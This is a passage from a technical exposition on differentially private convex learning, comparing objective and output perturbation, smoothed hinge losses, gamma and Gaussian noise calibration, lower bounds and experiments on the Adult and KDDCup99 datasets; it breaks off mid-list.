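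The hinge loss of support vector machines breaks the conditions only at its kink, but this is enough to destroy privacy in objective perturbation. The slope jumps from −1 to 0 at the kink, so a whole range of noise vectors leads to a minimiser θ that lies exactly on the kink of some record, where yθᵀx = 1. The published θ therefore satisfies that equation exactly with positive probability. If the dataset contains neither this record nor another with a kink in the same place, the probability is zero, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. An attacker who suspects that a certain person is in the data can compute yθᵀx, and a result of exactly 1 all but proves it.

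A kink in the penalty need not break privacy, because it is in the same place for every dataset. Kifer, Smith and Thakurta (2012), in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, proved that objective perturbation remains private with penalties such as the sum of absolute parameter values, and also when θ must stay inside a fixed convex set. Such a penalty makes some parameters exactly zero with positive probability, so the output has no density and the 2011 proof does not apply. Kifer and colleagues replace the penalty with a sequence of smooth approximations, each of which the 2011 proof covers. For any fixed noise vector, the minimisers of the smooth problems converge to the minimiser of the original one. They then prove a limit theorem that extends the privacy guarantee to the original problem, with either gamma or Gaussian noise.

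The privacy proof still requires a quadratic penalty in the objective, so the method adds one if necessary. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, which guarantees that a minimiser exists for every noise vector. Without it, if all the feature vectors were zero, the objective would be a constant plus bᵀθ/n, which has no minimum. Strong convexity also keeps every eigenvalue of the Hessian at nΛ or above. Without this lower bound, one record could multiply the determinant by an arbitrarily large factor, as in the counterexample to the 2008 proof.

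Kifer and colleagues also keep the condition that each record contributes a matrix of rank at most one to the Hessian. Generalised linear losses satisfy it. If a record could instead add curvature c in all d directions, the determinant ratio could reach (1 + c/(nΛ))^d. In the running example, that is 1.0025¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.28, and its logarithm, 0.25, is half the privacy budget. At d = 1,000, the logarithm would be 2.5.

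Like the proof for output perturbation, this proof assumes an exact minimiser, but the assumption is harder to relax here. If a solver stops at a gradient of length γ, the formula for b is off by up to nγ. With 10,000 records and γ = 10⁻⁴, the error can be as large as 1, half of the largest change in b that replacing a record can cause. A stricter tolerance shrinks this error but does not fix the proof, which also needs the determinant for the map from noise to output. Stopping the solver early gives a different map, and the 2011 proof does not show that this map is one-to-one.

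IBM's code returns the perturbed objective as a function for the caller to minimise, so the caller's solver has to find the exact minimum that the privacy guarantee assumes. Ordinary optimisation software usually finds only an approximate one. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024) point out in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* that this mismatch led to variants that tolerate an approximate solution, usually by adding a little more noise at the end.

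### Support vector machines with a smoothed hinge

Besides the smoothed hinge loss with c = 3/(4h), Chaudhuri and colleagues offer a second replacement for the hinge loss, the Huber loss:

- 0 for z > 1 + h
- (1 + h − z)²/(4h) for |1 − z| ≤ h
- 1 − z for z < 1 − h

The second derivative of the Huber loss is 1/(2h) between 1 − h and 1 + h and zero elsewhere, so c = 1/(2h). No other loss whose slope rises from −1 to 0 over an interval of that width can have a smaller c, because its second derivative must average 1/(2h) there.

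The second derivative of the Huber loss jumps at z = 1 − h and z = 1 + h, so the loss does not meet the conditions of the proof. The jumps are harmless because the slope is continuous. For each record, the values of θ that put z at one of these points form two hyperplanes. The map from θ to b turns these into sets of zero volume, so the noise falls in them with probability zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues can therefore discard these outputs and apply the original argument to the rest. With the plain hinge loss, the corresponding set of noise vectors has positive volume, so the argument fails for that loss.

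The largest gap between the Huber and hinge losses is h/4, at z = 1. In the running example with h = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.025 per record and c is 5. The deduction is then 2 log(1.05) ≈ 0.098, which raises the mean noise length from 404 to 497. When h is below about 0.018, the deduction would exceed the budget of 0.5, so the second branch applies. At h = 0.01, that branch raises the total regularisation from 0.01 to 0.038 and the mean noise length to 800. There seems little reason to make h that small, since the Huber loss is already close to the hinge loss at h = 0.1.

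The accuracy theorem for the Huber loss tells a similar story. It gives the number of records sufficient for the private model's population loss to exceed that of a reference model θ₀ by at most a chosen amount a. Up to a constant, that number is the largest of three terms, and only one of them involves h:

‖θ₀‖²/(h·a·ε).

Another term grows with d and does not depend on h, so in high dimension h can be quite small before it affects the requirement at all. (The theorem as printed tells the reader to run the algorithm with c = 1/4, the value for logistic loss. This must be a slip for 1/(2h), and following it with a small h would make the deduction far too small.)

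### Nonlinear kernels

Objective perturbation handles nonlinear kernels through the same random features as output perturbation. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x̃‖²), Chaudhuri and colleagues' algorithm draws m random frequency vectors ω from a normal distribution with variance 2γ in each coordinate, and m phases ψ uniformly between −π and π. It then replaces each person's x with the m numbers √(2/m)·cos(ωᵀx + ψ) and trains a private linear model on them. The noise has m dimensions instead of d, and with 1,000 features its mean length in the running example rises to about 4,040. The privacy proof assumes that feature vectors have a maximum length of 1, but the new vectors, though typically of length 1, can be as long as √2. An implementation should therefore clip them, or use the cosine and sine of each ωᵀx as a pair, scaled by 1/√m, which makes the length exactly 1.

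## When noise in the objective costs less accuracy than noise in the output

Output perturbation adds almost the same random vector to the parameters as objective perturbation adds to the gradient, but divided by Λ. In the running example (n = 10,000, d = 100, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5), objective perturbation shifts the gradient by a random vector of length about 0.04, and output perturbation shifts the parameters by one of length about 4. The factor of Λ comes from the noise parameter β, which is nΛε/2 for the output noise and nε′/2 for the gradient shift b/n, where ε′ differs slightly from ε. In objective perturbation, the minimisation also turns the gradient shift into a parameter shift, but it divides by the actual curvature of the objective, which is at least Λ and can be much larger.

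### The cost along one direction

Near its minimiser, J is approximately quadratic, so moving a distance r from the minimiser along an eigenvector of its Hessian with curvature h raises J by about ½hr² (here h is not the half-width of the smoothed hinge loss). Let s be the component of the gradient shift along the same eigenvector.

Output perturbation moves the parameters by s/Λ, which costs ½h(s/Λ)². Objective perturbation moves them to the point where the slope of the quadratic, hr, cancels s. That point is at distance s/h, so the cost is ½h(s/h)² = ½s²/h. The ratio of the two costs is

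(h/Λ)².

Output noise does the most harm in directions where the objective curves sharply, because a small error in the parameters there raises the objective a lot. Objective perturbation moves the parameters less in those directions. In a flat direction, where only the penalty supplies curvature, h = Λ and objective perturbation loses this advantage. It is then very slightly worse than output noise, because ε′ is smaller than ε.

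### How much curvature the data can supply

The data's total curvature over all directions is the average of ℓ″(yᵢθᵀxᵢ)‖xᵢ‖². For logistic loss, it reaches its maximum of 1/4 only if every feature vector has length 1 and every prediction is 50%. A prediction of 90% contributes only 0.09, even with a feature vector of length 1.

Spread evenly over 100 directions, the full 1/4 adds 0.0025 to each. The table gives the resulting expected increase in J, summed over all directions, for the running example and for a larger dataset with a weaker penalty:

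| n | Λ | h | (h/Λ)² | Cost of output noise | Cost of objective noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 680 | 0.021 | 0.00003 |

For comparison, a model with all parameters at zero has a loss of 0.69. In the running example, both methods noticeably reduce accuracy, and the choice between them matters little. With a million records and the weaker penalty, objective perturbation loses almost no accuracy, while output perturbation still loses a noticeable amount.

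Real data rarely spread their curvature evenly across directions. In the extreme case, all of it lies along one direction and the other 99 are flat. The accuracy lost to output noise is unchanged, because it depends only on the sum of the curvatures. The accuracy lost to objective noise in the second row rises to 0.0008, and almost all of that comes from the flat directions. The overall ratio of output-noise loss to objective-noise loss falls from about 680 to 26.

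The even-spread figure still overstates the practical difference, because it compares the methods at the same Λ, and users of output perturbation can raise Λ to reduce the noise. Suppose that the data curvature is 0.0025 in every direction and that the minimiser without a penalty has length 10. A penalty shortens the minimiser by a fraction Λ/(Λ + 0.0025), and both this shrinkage and the noise add to the training loss. With a million records, the lowest added loss for output perturbation is 0.0035, at Λ ≈ 0.00035. For objective perturbation it is 0.00004, at Λ ≈ 0.000013, which is still lower by a factor of almost 90. With 10,000 records, the lowest added loss is 0.100 for output perturbation and 0.091 for objective perturbation. Setting all parameters to zero would add 0.125, so neither method learns much from 10,000 records.

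*Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) argues that neither method can use "expected curvature", a measure of typical rather than minimum curvature, to improve its accuracy guarantee, because neither adds noise during training. This is right for output perturbation but seems too pessimistic for objective perturbation, which adds noise before training, so that minimising the objective divides the noise by whatever curvature the data have. A guarantee for every dataset must still allow for flat directions, but accuracy on a particular dataset can be much better than that guarantee implies.

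### The sample-size theorems of 2011

The accuracy theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues give an n large enough for the private model's population loss to exceed that of a reference model θ₀ by at most a, with probability at least 1 − 2p. Up to an unspecified constant, n must exceed the largest term in the method's column:

| Source of the requirement | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
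|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling error | ‖θ₀‖² log(1/p)/a² | ‖θ₀‖² log(1/p)/a² |
| Noise, with curvature from the penalty | d log(d/p)‖θ₀‖/(aε) | d log(d/p)‖θ₀‖/(aε) |
| Noise, with curvature from the data | √c · d log(d/p)‖θ₀‖²/(a^(3/2)ε) | none |
| Privacy budget spent on the determinants | none | c‖θ₀‖²/(aε) |

The sampling term has the same form as the requirement for training without privacy. The determinant term ensures that nΛ is large enough to leave at least half of ε for the noise. It does not grow with d, so it is rarely the largest term when d is large.

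The important difference is that output perturbation has an extra term for the data's curvature. Dividing this term by the noise term that both methods share gives √c‖θ₀‖/√a. For logistic loss with a reference model of length ‖θ₀‖ = 10 and a target error of a = 0.01, the ratio is 50, so the theorems require roughly fifty times as many records for output perturbation. The ratio grows as the target error shrinks or the reference model gets longer. Chaudhuri and colleagues associate longer reference models with harder problems, because 1/‖θ₀‖ is the margin between the classes in a support vector machine. They therefore expect objective perturbation to have its largest advantage on hard problems.

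The extra term comes from the same calculation as the ratio (h/Λ)², with worst-case values in place of h. Write G = d log(d/p)/(nε). With probability at least 1 − p, the gradient shift is no longer than about 2G, and the noise raises the regularised training loss by at most

2(c + Λ)G²/Λ² for output perturbation, and
4G²/Λ for objective perturbation.

The output bound is ½h(2G/Λ)² with h at its largest possible value, c + Λ. The objective bound replaces h with its smallest possible value, Λ, and is looser than necessary by a factor of two. (Its proof also uses ε where ε′ belongs, but this changes only the constant.)

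Both proofs then set Λ = a/‖θ₀‖², so that the penalty on θ₀ adds only a/2 to the loss. The step from training data to the population doubles the noise bounds and adds a term of order log(1/p)/(nΛ), which produces the sampling requirement. Substituting this Λ and requiring the noise to cost no more than about a gives

a ≈ c^(1/3) ‖θ₀‖^(4/3) (d log(d/p)/(nε))^(2/3) for output perturbation, and
a ≈ ‖θ₀‖ d log(d/p)/(nε) for objective perturbation.

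Up to logarithms and norms, the privacy error of output perturbation scales as (d/(nε))^(2/3) when the data-curvature term dominates, and that of objective perturbation scales as d/(nε) when the shared noise term dominates. With ten times as many records, the privacy error falls by a factor of ten for objective perturbation but only by a factor of about 4.6 for output perturbation. Sampling error falls more slowly than either, as 1/√n, so with enough data it becomes the larger part of the total for both methods.

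### What the theorems leave open

The theorems give upper bounds, so a larger bound does not prove a larger error. The output bound is especially loose in high dimension because it is derived as if all the noise pointed along a direction with curvature c + Λ, but the data's curvature sums to at most c over all directions. The average data curvature along a random direction is therefore at most c/d. Using c/d to bound the expected training loss makes the extra term √d times smaller, so the fiftyfold difference in the example above shrinks to about five at d = 100. The exponent of n stays at 2/3, so objective perturbation keeps its advantage on large datasets.

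Jain and Thakurta (2014), in *(Near) Dimension Independent Risk Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*, also call the earlier analysis loose. With Gaussian noise, they proved nearly the same population bound for both methods, of order 1/(ε√n) ignoring norms and logarithms. The bound for objective perturbation has an extra factor of log² n, which they suspect comes from their proof. Some of the difference between the 2011 theorems therefore comes from the analysis. But similar upper bounds don't show that the methods perform equally well, and the quadratic calculation shows a real difference whenever the data contribute much more curvature than the penalty.

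The bound for objective perturbation leaves less room for improvement. According to *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, objective perturbation's d/(nε) rate for training loss nearly matches a lower bound that Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved for every ε-DP algorithm. No ε-DP method can therefore have a substantially better guarantee across all datasets, though some may do better on particular ones.

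Output perturbation is more accurate in some settings. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2024), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, derived precise error formulas for Gaussian noise when d grows in proportion to n. They measured error as distance from the true parameters and defined neighbouring datasets as those that differ by adding or removing one record. For many privacy levels, neither method was better at every ratio d/n, though they note that this result depends heavily on the privacy bounds used.

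The curvature calculation suggests why. In that setting nΛ stays fixed as n grows, so the share of the privacy budget that objective perturbation uses for the determinants does not shrink. The method then needs a larger gradient shift than the one corresponding to output perturbation's noise. It can compensate only if the data provide enough curvature per direction, which requires many records per parameter.

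### The experiments on Adult and KDDCup99

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate tested the two methods on two public datasets. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a quarter of the people do, so a classifier that always answers "no" has an error of about 0.25. KDDCup99 contains about five million network connections, and the task is to detect denial-of-service attacks. About a fifth of its records have the positive label, so a classifier that always predicts the negative label has an error of about 0.2. The first experiments used 45,220 records from Adult and a random 70,000 from KDDCup99.

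They removed Adult records with missing values and turned each categorical attribute into binary features, which gave 105 features for Adult and 119 for KDDCup99. They then scaled every column to a maximum of 1 and every record to a length of at most 1. Scaling a record by its own length is safe, but the maximum of a numerical column depends on other people's records, so strictly speaking the stated ε does not cover the column scaling.

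They trained logistic regression and a support vector machine with the Huber loss of half-width 0.5, for ε between 0.05 and 0.5. For each method they picked the Λ with the lowest error at ε = 0.1 and kept it for every other ε. This choice was not private either. The errors are averages over ten-fold cross-validation and, for the private methods, 50 runs of the random training procedure. At ε = 0.1, the lowest test errors were:

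| Dataset and loss | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 0.1533 | 0.2395 | 0.2161 |
| Adult, Huber | 0.1521 | 0.2376 | 0.2046 |
| KDDCup99, logistic | 0.0016 | 0.0304 | 0.0113 |
| KDDCup99, Huber | 0.0013 | 0.0092 | 0.0064 |

Objective perturbation had the lower error in all four cases. On Adult, output perturbation was barely better than always answering "no". Objective perturbation achieved about a third of non-private logistic regression's improvement over that constant answer, and almost half with the Huber loss. On KDDCup99, both methods were useful, but even objective perturbation made several times as many mistakes as non-private training.

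The errors at other values of Λ are more informative, because they can be compared with the curvature calculation. The table gives the logistic regression errors at ε = 0.1, with output perturbation first in each pair. The second column is the largest value that the cost ratio could take on Adult, with the data's curvature at its maximum and evenly spread:

| Λ | Largest cost ratio | Adult: output, objective | KDDCup99: output, objective |
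|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 1.2 | 0.2456, 0.2475 | 0.0678, 0.0591 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.2395, 0.2305 | 0.0304, 0.0285 |
| 0.0032 | 3.1 | 0.3163, 0.2161 | 0.0359, 0.0113 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 0.4310, 0.2369 | 0.1114, 0.0118 |
| 0.00032 | 73 | 0.4928, 0.2694 | 0.3518, 0.0196 |

With a strong penalty the two methods are almost equally accurate, and on the Adult dataset output perturbation is slightly more accurate at Λ = 0.032. As the penalty weakens, output perturbation loses accuracy much faster, as the calculation predicts. The best Λ on both datasets is 0.0032 for objective perturbation and 0.01 for output perturbation. A good part of objective perturbation's advantage comes from being able to use a weaker penalty.

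At still smaller values of Λ, objective perturbation's logistic regression error on Adult is 0.8248 at all three values from 10⁻⁴ down. The repetition is expected, since the algorithm is in its second branch there and raises the total regularisation to the same level each time, but the error is surprisingly large. Labelling everyone a high earner would give an error of only 0.75, and noise with a random direction should not make the classifier wrong so consistently. This suggests a fault in the code or the solver rather than a weakness of the method.

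Switching branches too late can explain a jump in the published Huber results on KDDCup99. The error is 0.0191 for Λ up to 10⁻⁵, rises to 0.1827 at Λ = 0.00032, and falls to 0.0123 at 0.001. With 63,000 training records per fold and c = 1, Λ = 0.00032 is just above the cut-off between the two branches, so the algorithm stays in the first. This leaves an ε′ of only about 0.002 out of 0.1, which makes the noise vector about 25 times longer than in the second branch.

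The advantage of objective perturbation also narrows as privacy weakens. On KDDCup99 with the Huber loss, output perturbation did almost as well at high ε. On both datasets, the error of the support vector machines sometimes rose slightly once ε passed 0.25, although a larger ε means less noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute this to the unequal class sizes, and the Adult figures for output perturbation support that explanation. At Λ = 0.01, the Huber classifier has an error of 0.2454 without noise and 0.2376 with noise at ε = 0.1. The heavily penalised classifier probably labels almost everyone a low earner, and a little noise moves some high earners to the correct side. Reducing the noise at that Λ brings the error back up.

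### Choosing Λ privately

Choosing Λ by testing models on the private records adds to the privacy loss. Public data from the same population, where available, avoid this cost. Otherwise, Chaudhuri and colleagues offer a private procedure:

1. List m values of Λ without looking at the private data, and split the records into m + 1 equal portions.
2. Train one private model on each of the first m portions, using a different Λ and the full ε each time.
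3. Count the mistakes zᵢ that each model makes on the last portion.
4. Publish model i with probability proportional to e^(−εzᵢ/2).

The random choice in the last step uses the exponential mechanism, a general method that McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 for choosing among options privately. At ε = 0.05, a model that makes 100 more mistakes than another is about 12 times less likely to be chosen.

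The whole procedure satisfies ε-DP because each person's record is in exactly one portion. A record in a training portion affects only one model, and that model is ε-DP. Replacing a record in the last portion changes each zᵢ by at most 1. Each weight and the sum of the weights therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

With probability at least 1 − p, the chosen model makes at most 2 log(m/p)/ε more mistakes on the last portion than the best candidate. For five candidates and p = 0.05, the bound is 184 extra mistakes at ε = 0.05 and 921 at ε = 0.01, or 0.7% and 3.7% of a validation set of 25,000 records. An extra 3.7% is larger than most of the error rates that good models achieve on KDDCup99, though the actual loss from choosing at random will often be smaller than the bound.

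Splitting the data usually reduces accuracy more. In the running example with five candidates, each model would train on 1,667 records instead of 10,000, and the random shift in its gradient would have a length of about 0.26 instead of 0.04.

Adult was too small for this procedure, so Chaudhuri and colleagues tested it only on KDDCup99, at ε = 0.01 and 0.05. They trained each of five candidate models on a separate set of 60,000 to 120,000 records and used another 25,000 for validation, so one tuned private model used between 325,000 and 625,000 records. The non-private models trained on 300,000 to 600,000 records, with all five values of Λ tried on the same set. Objective perturbation had a lower error than output perturbation in every comparison. The private methods usually improved with more data, while the non-private error stayed flat. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not train private models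 with a fixed Λ on all the records, so the results do not separate the error added by tuning from the rest of the error added by privacy.

Dividing the privacy budget instead of the training data would probably work better. All five candidates could train on the same five sixths of the records, each with ε/5, because their privacy losses would add up to ε. The length of the gradient shift depends almost entirely on the product of the number of training records and the privacy parameter, and that product is the same under both schemes. In the running example, the shift would again be about 0.26, but each model would train on 8,333 records instead of 1,667 and so have less sampling error.

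## How the noise distribution sets the cost of dimension

Both methods have so far used gamma noise, whose mean length grows in proportion to the number of parameters d. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal number with variance σ² to every coordinate, so its length is about σ√d. It cannot satisfy pure differential privacy, but it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP when σ is large enough. For a vector with sensitivity S, the classic formula is

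σ = S√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

The minimiser has sensitivity S of at most 2/(nΛ), so output perturbation using Gaussian noise with this σ is approximately differentially private. In the running example (n = 10,000, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵), S is 0.02 whatever the dimension, provided that feature vectors still have length at most 1. The table shows the mean length of the noise for different values of d, and its last column uses the smallest σ that satisfies the definition.

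| d | Gamma noise | Gaussian, classic formula | Gaussian, smallest σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 19 | 14 |

Under the classic formula, gamma and Gaussian noise have the same length at d = 2 ln(1.25/δ), which is about 23 here and does not depend on S or ε. With the smallest σ, the crossing is near d = 12. Below the crossing, gamma noise is the better choice because it is shorter and gives a stronger guarantee.

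In *Differential privacy for symmetric log-concave mechanisms*, Vinterbo (2022) found that Laplace noise added to a single number has a smaller variance than Gaussian noise whenever ε is at least 0.05 and δ is at most 0.001. He also proved that the Gaussian σ grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The growth is slow, and reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ increases σ by only about 40%. Vinterbo acknowledges that his extension to vectors contained an error.

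### Why pure differential privacy needs longer noise

Suppose that replacing one record moves the minimiser from θ₁ to θ₂, and write v = θ₁ − θ₂. If the data was D and the noise was b, the privacy loss of Gaussian noise is

(‖b + v‖² − ‖b‖²)/(2σ²) = (2bᵀv + ‖v‖²)/(2σ²).

The privacy loss depends on the noise only through bᵀv, which is determined by the noise's component along the line joining the two possible minimisers. The components in the other d − 1 directions cancel, so they give no information about which dataset was used. The privacy loss therefore follows a normal distribution with mean ‖v‖²/(2σ²) and variance ‖v‖²/σ², and d appears in neither. The noise vector gets longer as d grows only because it has more coordinates.

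Pure differential privacy limits the privacy loss at every output, including outputs that almost never occur. If a record can move the minimiser by a distance S in any direction, the noise density can fall by a factor of at most e^ε over each distance S. At distance r from the centre, the density is therefore at least about e^(−εr/S) times its central value. Since the volume at distance r grows as r^(d−1), most of the noise lies near r = (d − 1)S/ε or beyond. Gamma noise decays at the fastest permitted rate. The Gaussian density falls faster and faster with distance, so Gaussian noise has a typical length of only σ√d.

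For gamma noise, the loss reaches ε only when b points exactly along v. In high dimension, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the typical loss is about ε/√d. In the running example, this is 0.05, a tenth of the maximum the guarantee allows.

### Calibrating Gaussian noise

The classic formula adds more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that Gaussian noise satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if and only if

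Φ(S/(2σ) − εσ/S) − e^ε · Φ(−S/(2σ) − εσ/S) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. The left-hand side increases with the distance between the two possible minimisers, so checking it at the largest distance S covers every pair of neighbours. It has no closed-form solution for σ, but a binary search finds one quickly.

The classic proof calls for more noise than necessary for two reasons. It requires the privacy loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ, which is a stricter condition than the definition of privacy, and it bounds the normal probability instead of computing it exactly. In the running example, the classic σ is 9.7 times S. Using the exact normal probability lowers it to 8.6 times S, and also using the exact definition lowers it to 7.0 times S. At this lowest σ, the privacy loss exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.0003, thirty times δ, but the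 excess is usually so small that the definition still holds. Compared with the classic σ, the noise length falls from 1.9 to 1.4 and the variance falls by 47%. Balle and Wang found that the variance fell by at least a third across their experiments.

The classic formula also has a limited range, since its proof assumes that ε is below 1. It makes σ shrink as 1/ε, but for any δ of practical interest, a valid σ must be at least S/√(2ε). With less noise, the average privacy loss S²/(2σ²) would be above ε, and the loss would exceed ε more than half the time. Since 1/ε shrinks faster than 1/√ε, the formula gives too little noise once ε is large enough. That threshold depends on δ, and the exact condition puts it a little above 8 for δ = 10⁻⁵. As ε approaches zero, the formula's σ grows without bound, even though σ = S/(2δ) satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

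Knowing the noise distribution can help to remove some of the noise after it has been added. Balle and Wang suggest shrinking the noisy vector towards zero, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the published output. Suppose that the minimiser's coordinates behave like normal draws and its length is 11.8, the maximum in the running example. At d = 10,000, the best shrinkage multiplies the vector by about 0.4 and reduces the expected squared error from 198 to 82. For a linear classifier, shrinkage can improve only the predicted probabilities, since multiplying all parameters by the same positive number changes no predicted label.

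### The two methods with √d in place of d

The accuracy bounds for the two methods depend on the noise through the length of the gradient shift. With gamma noise, that length is of order d/(nε), and with Gaussian noise it is of order √(d log(1/δ))/(nε). Objective perturbation can use Gaussian noise too, although its privacy proof needs more work. Repeating the calculation from the 2011 theorems with the shorter shift gives a privacy error of about

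c^(1/3) ‖θ₀‖^(4/3) (√(d log(1/δ))/(nε))^(2/3) for output perturbation, and
‖θ₀‖ √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) for objective perturbation.

Going from 100 to 10,000 features multiplies the bound for objective perturbation by 10, compared with at least 100 under gamma noise. For output perturbation, the factor is 4.6, compared with at least 22 under gamma noise. The choice of noise does not change how either bound depends on n.

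In the running example, allowing a δ of 10⁻⁵ reduces the expected squared length of the noise in output perturbation from about 16 to 2. If the data's curvature is at its maximum and evenly spread, the expected increase in the regularised loss J falls from 0.10 to 0.012. The improvement grows with the dimension.

### Lower bounds: how much of the cost is unavoidable

A better noise distribution might conceivably remove the dependence on d altogether. Bassily and colleagues ruled this out for convex losses in general. For losses with slope at most 1 and parameter vectors confined to the unit ball, they proved three more lower bounds besides the d/(nε) bound for pure privacy, all for the excess risk on the worst training dataset. Objective perturbation comes close to these limits if the loss is smooth enough. The table leaves out constants, and all the bounds stop growing once they reach the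 risk of a trivial model:

| Loss and guarantee | Objective perturbation | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, ε-DP | d/(nε) | d/(nε) |
| Convex, (ε, δ)-DP | √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) | √d/(nε) |
| Strongly convex, ε-DP | d²/(Λn²ε²) | d²/(n²ε²) |
| Strongly convex, (ε, δ)-DP | d log(1/δ)/(Λn²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |

The strongly convex lower bounds use an example whose curvature is 1, so they match the upper bounds only when Λ is a constant.

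All four proofs turn an accurate private minimiser into an accurate private average. In the convex case, the loss is −θᵀx. Its minimiser over the unit ball points in the direction of the average record, and this direction is enough to recover the average because the hard datasets all have averages of nearly the same known length. In the strongly convex case, the loss is ½‖θ − x‖², whose minimiser is the average itself.

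**Packing, for pure privacy.** Take 2^(d/2) vectors with coordinates ±1/√d, chosen so that any two are at least 1/8 apart. For each vector, form a dataset of n identical copies. Suppose that an ε-DP algorithm estimates the average of every such dataset to within 1/16 with probability at least ½. The balls of radius 1/16 around the vectors do not overlap. Changing one dataset into another means replacing n records, and each replacement changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. When the algorithm runs on the first dataset, its output must therefore land in each of the other balls with probability at least ½e^(−nε). Since these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1,

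2^(d/2) · ½e^(−nε) ≤ 1,

which requires n to be at least about 0.35d/ε. With fewer records, the algorithm must fail on one of the datasets. For larger n, Bassily and colleagues pad the hard dataset with pairs of records that cancel each other out, which dilutes the average and gives the d/(nε) bound. The constants are tiny: their proof gives an error of d/(320nε) in the average, or 0.00006 in the running example. The bound therefore describes how the error must grow and tells a practitioner little about its size.

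The packing argument fails under approximate privacy because it requires the guarantee to hold when all n records are replaced. When k records change, the δ term grows to roughly e^(kε)·δ, so the guarantee becomes vacuous once k exceeds about log(1/δ)/ε.

For approximate differential privacy, the lower bound comes from fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated copies of digital content. Each user receives a copy with a hidden pattern of marks, and a tracing procedure can identify at least one culprit even if several users combine their copies. In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), Bun, Ullman and Vadhan used these patterns as personal records with d columns. Given reasonably accurate averages of the columns, the tracing procedure identifies someone in the dataset, and it almost never identifies someone who is not. But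 if the algorithm that released the averages were private, the procedure would identify that person almost as often after their record was replaced, so an accurate algorithm cannot be private. The codes need about n² columns to trace n people, so a private algorithm can be accurate only if n is at least of order √d. The tracing procedure closely resembles one that Homer and colleagues used in 2008 to expose people in public genetic datasets.

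The √d bound for approximate privacy in the table lacks the factor √log(1/δ) that Gaussian noise pays. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, showed that for averages this factor is necessary. To publish the averages of d yes-or-no attributes with an average error of α, an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm needs

n ≥ constant × √(d log(1/δ))/(αε).

The proof takes an algorithm for n records and runs it on n/k distinct records, each copied k times. Copying weakens the privacy guarantee from ε to kε, but with k of order log(1/δ)/ε, the guarantee is still strong enough for the tracing argument to work. That argument gives a lower bound on n/k, the number of distinct people, so the lower bound on n is k times larger.

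The bound holds for δ from a little below 1/n down to an exponentially small value. When log(1/δ) reaches d, the bound becomes d/(αε), the same as for pure privacy. This agrees with the comparison of the two noise lengths, in which Gaussian noise loses its advantage once 2 ln(1.25/δ) exceeds d. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) proves lower bounds for very small δ directly. It converts an approximately private algorithm into a purely private one, so a lower bound for pure privacy also applies to approximately private algorithms whose δ is small enough.

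Gaussian noise is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible for releasing averages, as long as log(1/δ) is well below d, so other noise distributions can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

Objective perturbation can use the hinge loss only after smoothing. Bassily and colleagues constructed two datasets, with a single parameter θ, to show that no half-width h works well on both. On one, smoothing moves the minimiser and adds about h to the excess risk. On the other, a small h requires a large penalty for privacy, which pulls θ towards zero and adds about 1/(nh). The larger of these two increases is at least of order 1/√n, while the best private algorithms achieve an excess risk of about 1/n.

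### When the dimension stops mattering

The lower bounds for ERM assume that θ lies in a ball. Without this constraint, the dependence on d can disappear for generalised linear losses, which include logistic regression. For Gaussian variants of both methods, Jain and Thakurta's population risk bound is of order 1/(ε√n), which does not depend on d.

In Jain and Thakurta's analysis of output perturbation, the noise b changes a person's score θᵀx by bᵀx. If b is Gaussian, this change is normal with standard deviation σ‖x‖, whatever the dimension d. A loss with slope at most 1 then changes by at most |bᵀx|, which is less than σ on average. Earlier analyses used the full length of b instead, which introduced an unnecessary factor of √d.

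In the running example, Gaussian noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.14 to the score of a person with ‖x‖ = 1. This typically moves a predicted probability of 0.70 to 0.67 or 0.73. The same would hold with 10,000 features, even though the noise vector would be longer than the minimiser. With gamma noise, the standard deviation of the error grows as √d, from 0.4 at d = 100 to 4 at d = 10,000.

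The increase of 0.012 in J shows the same effect. Only about 0.0025 of it comes from higher average loss on the data. The rest is the penalty on a longer parameter vector, which does not affect anyone's prediction.

For objective perturbation, the distribution of the output is harder to describe, so Jain and Thakurta rewrite the objective. By completing the square,

(Λ/2)‖θ‖² + bᵀθ/n = (Λ/2)‖θ + b/(nΛ)‖² − a constant.

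The random linear term moves the centre of the penalty from zero to −b/(nΛ). The published vector is this random centre plus a correction fitted to the data, so the analysis of output perturbation can be reused.

Their result needs several conditions:

- the loss is a generalised linear loss with bounded slope (objective perturbation also needs a bounded second derivative);
- feature vectors have bounded Euclidean length;
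- the penalty is the squared length of θ, with Λ of order 1/(‖θ*‖√n), where θ* is the best parameter vector for the population;
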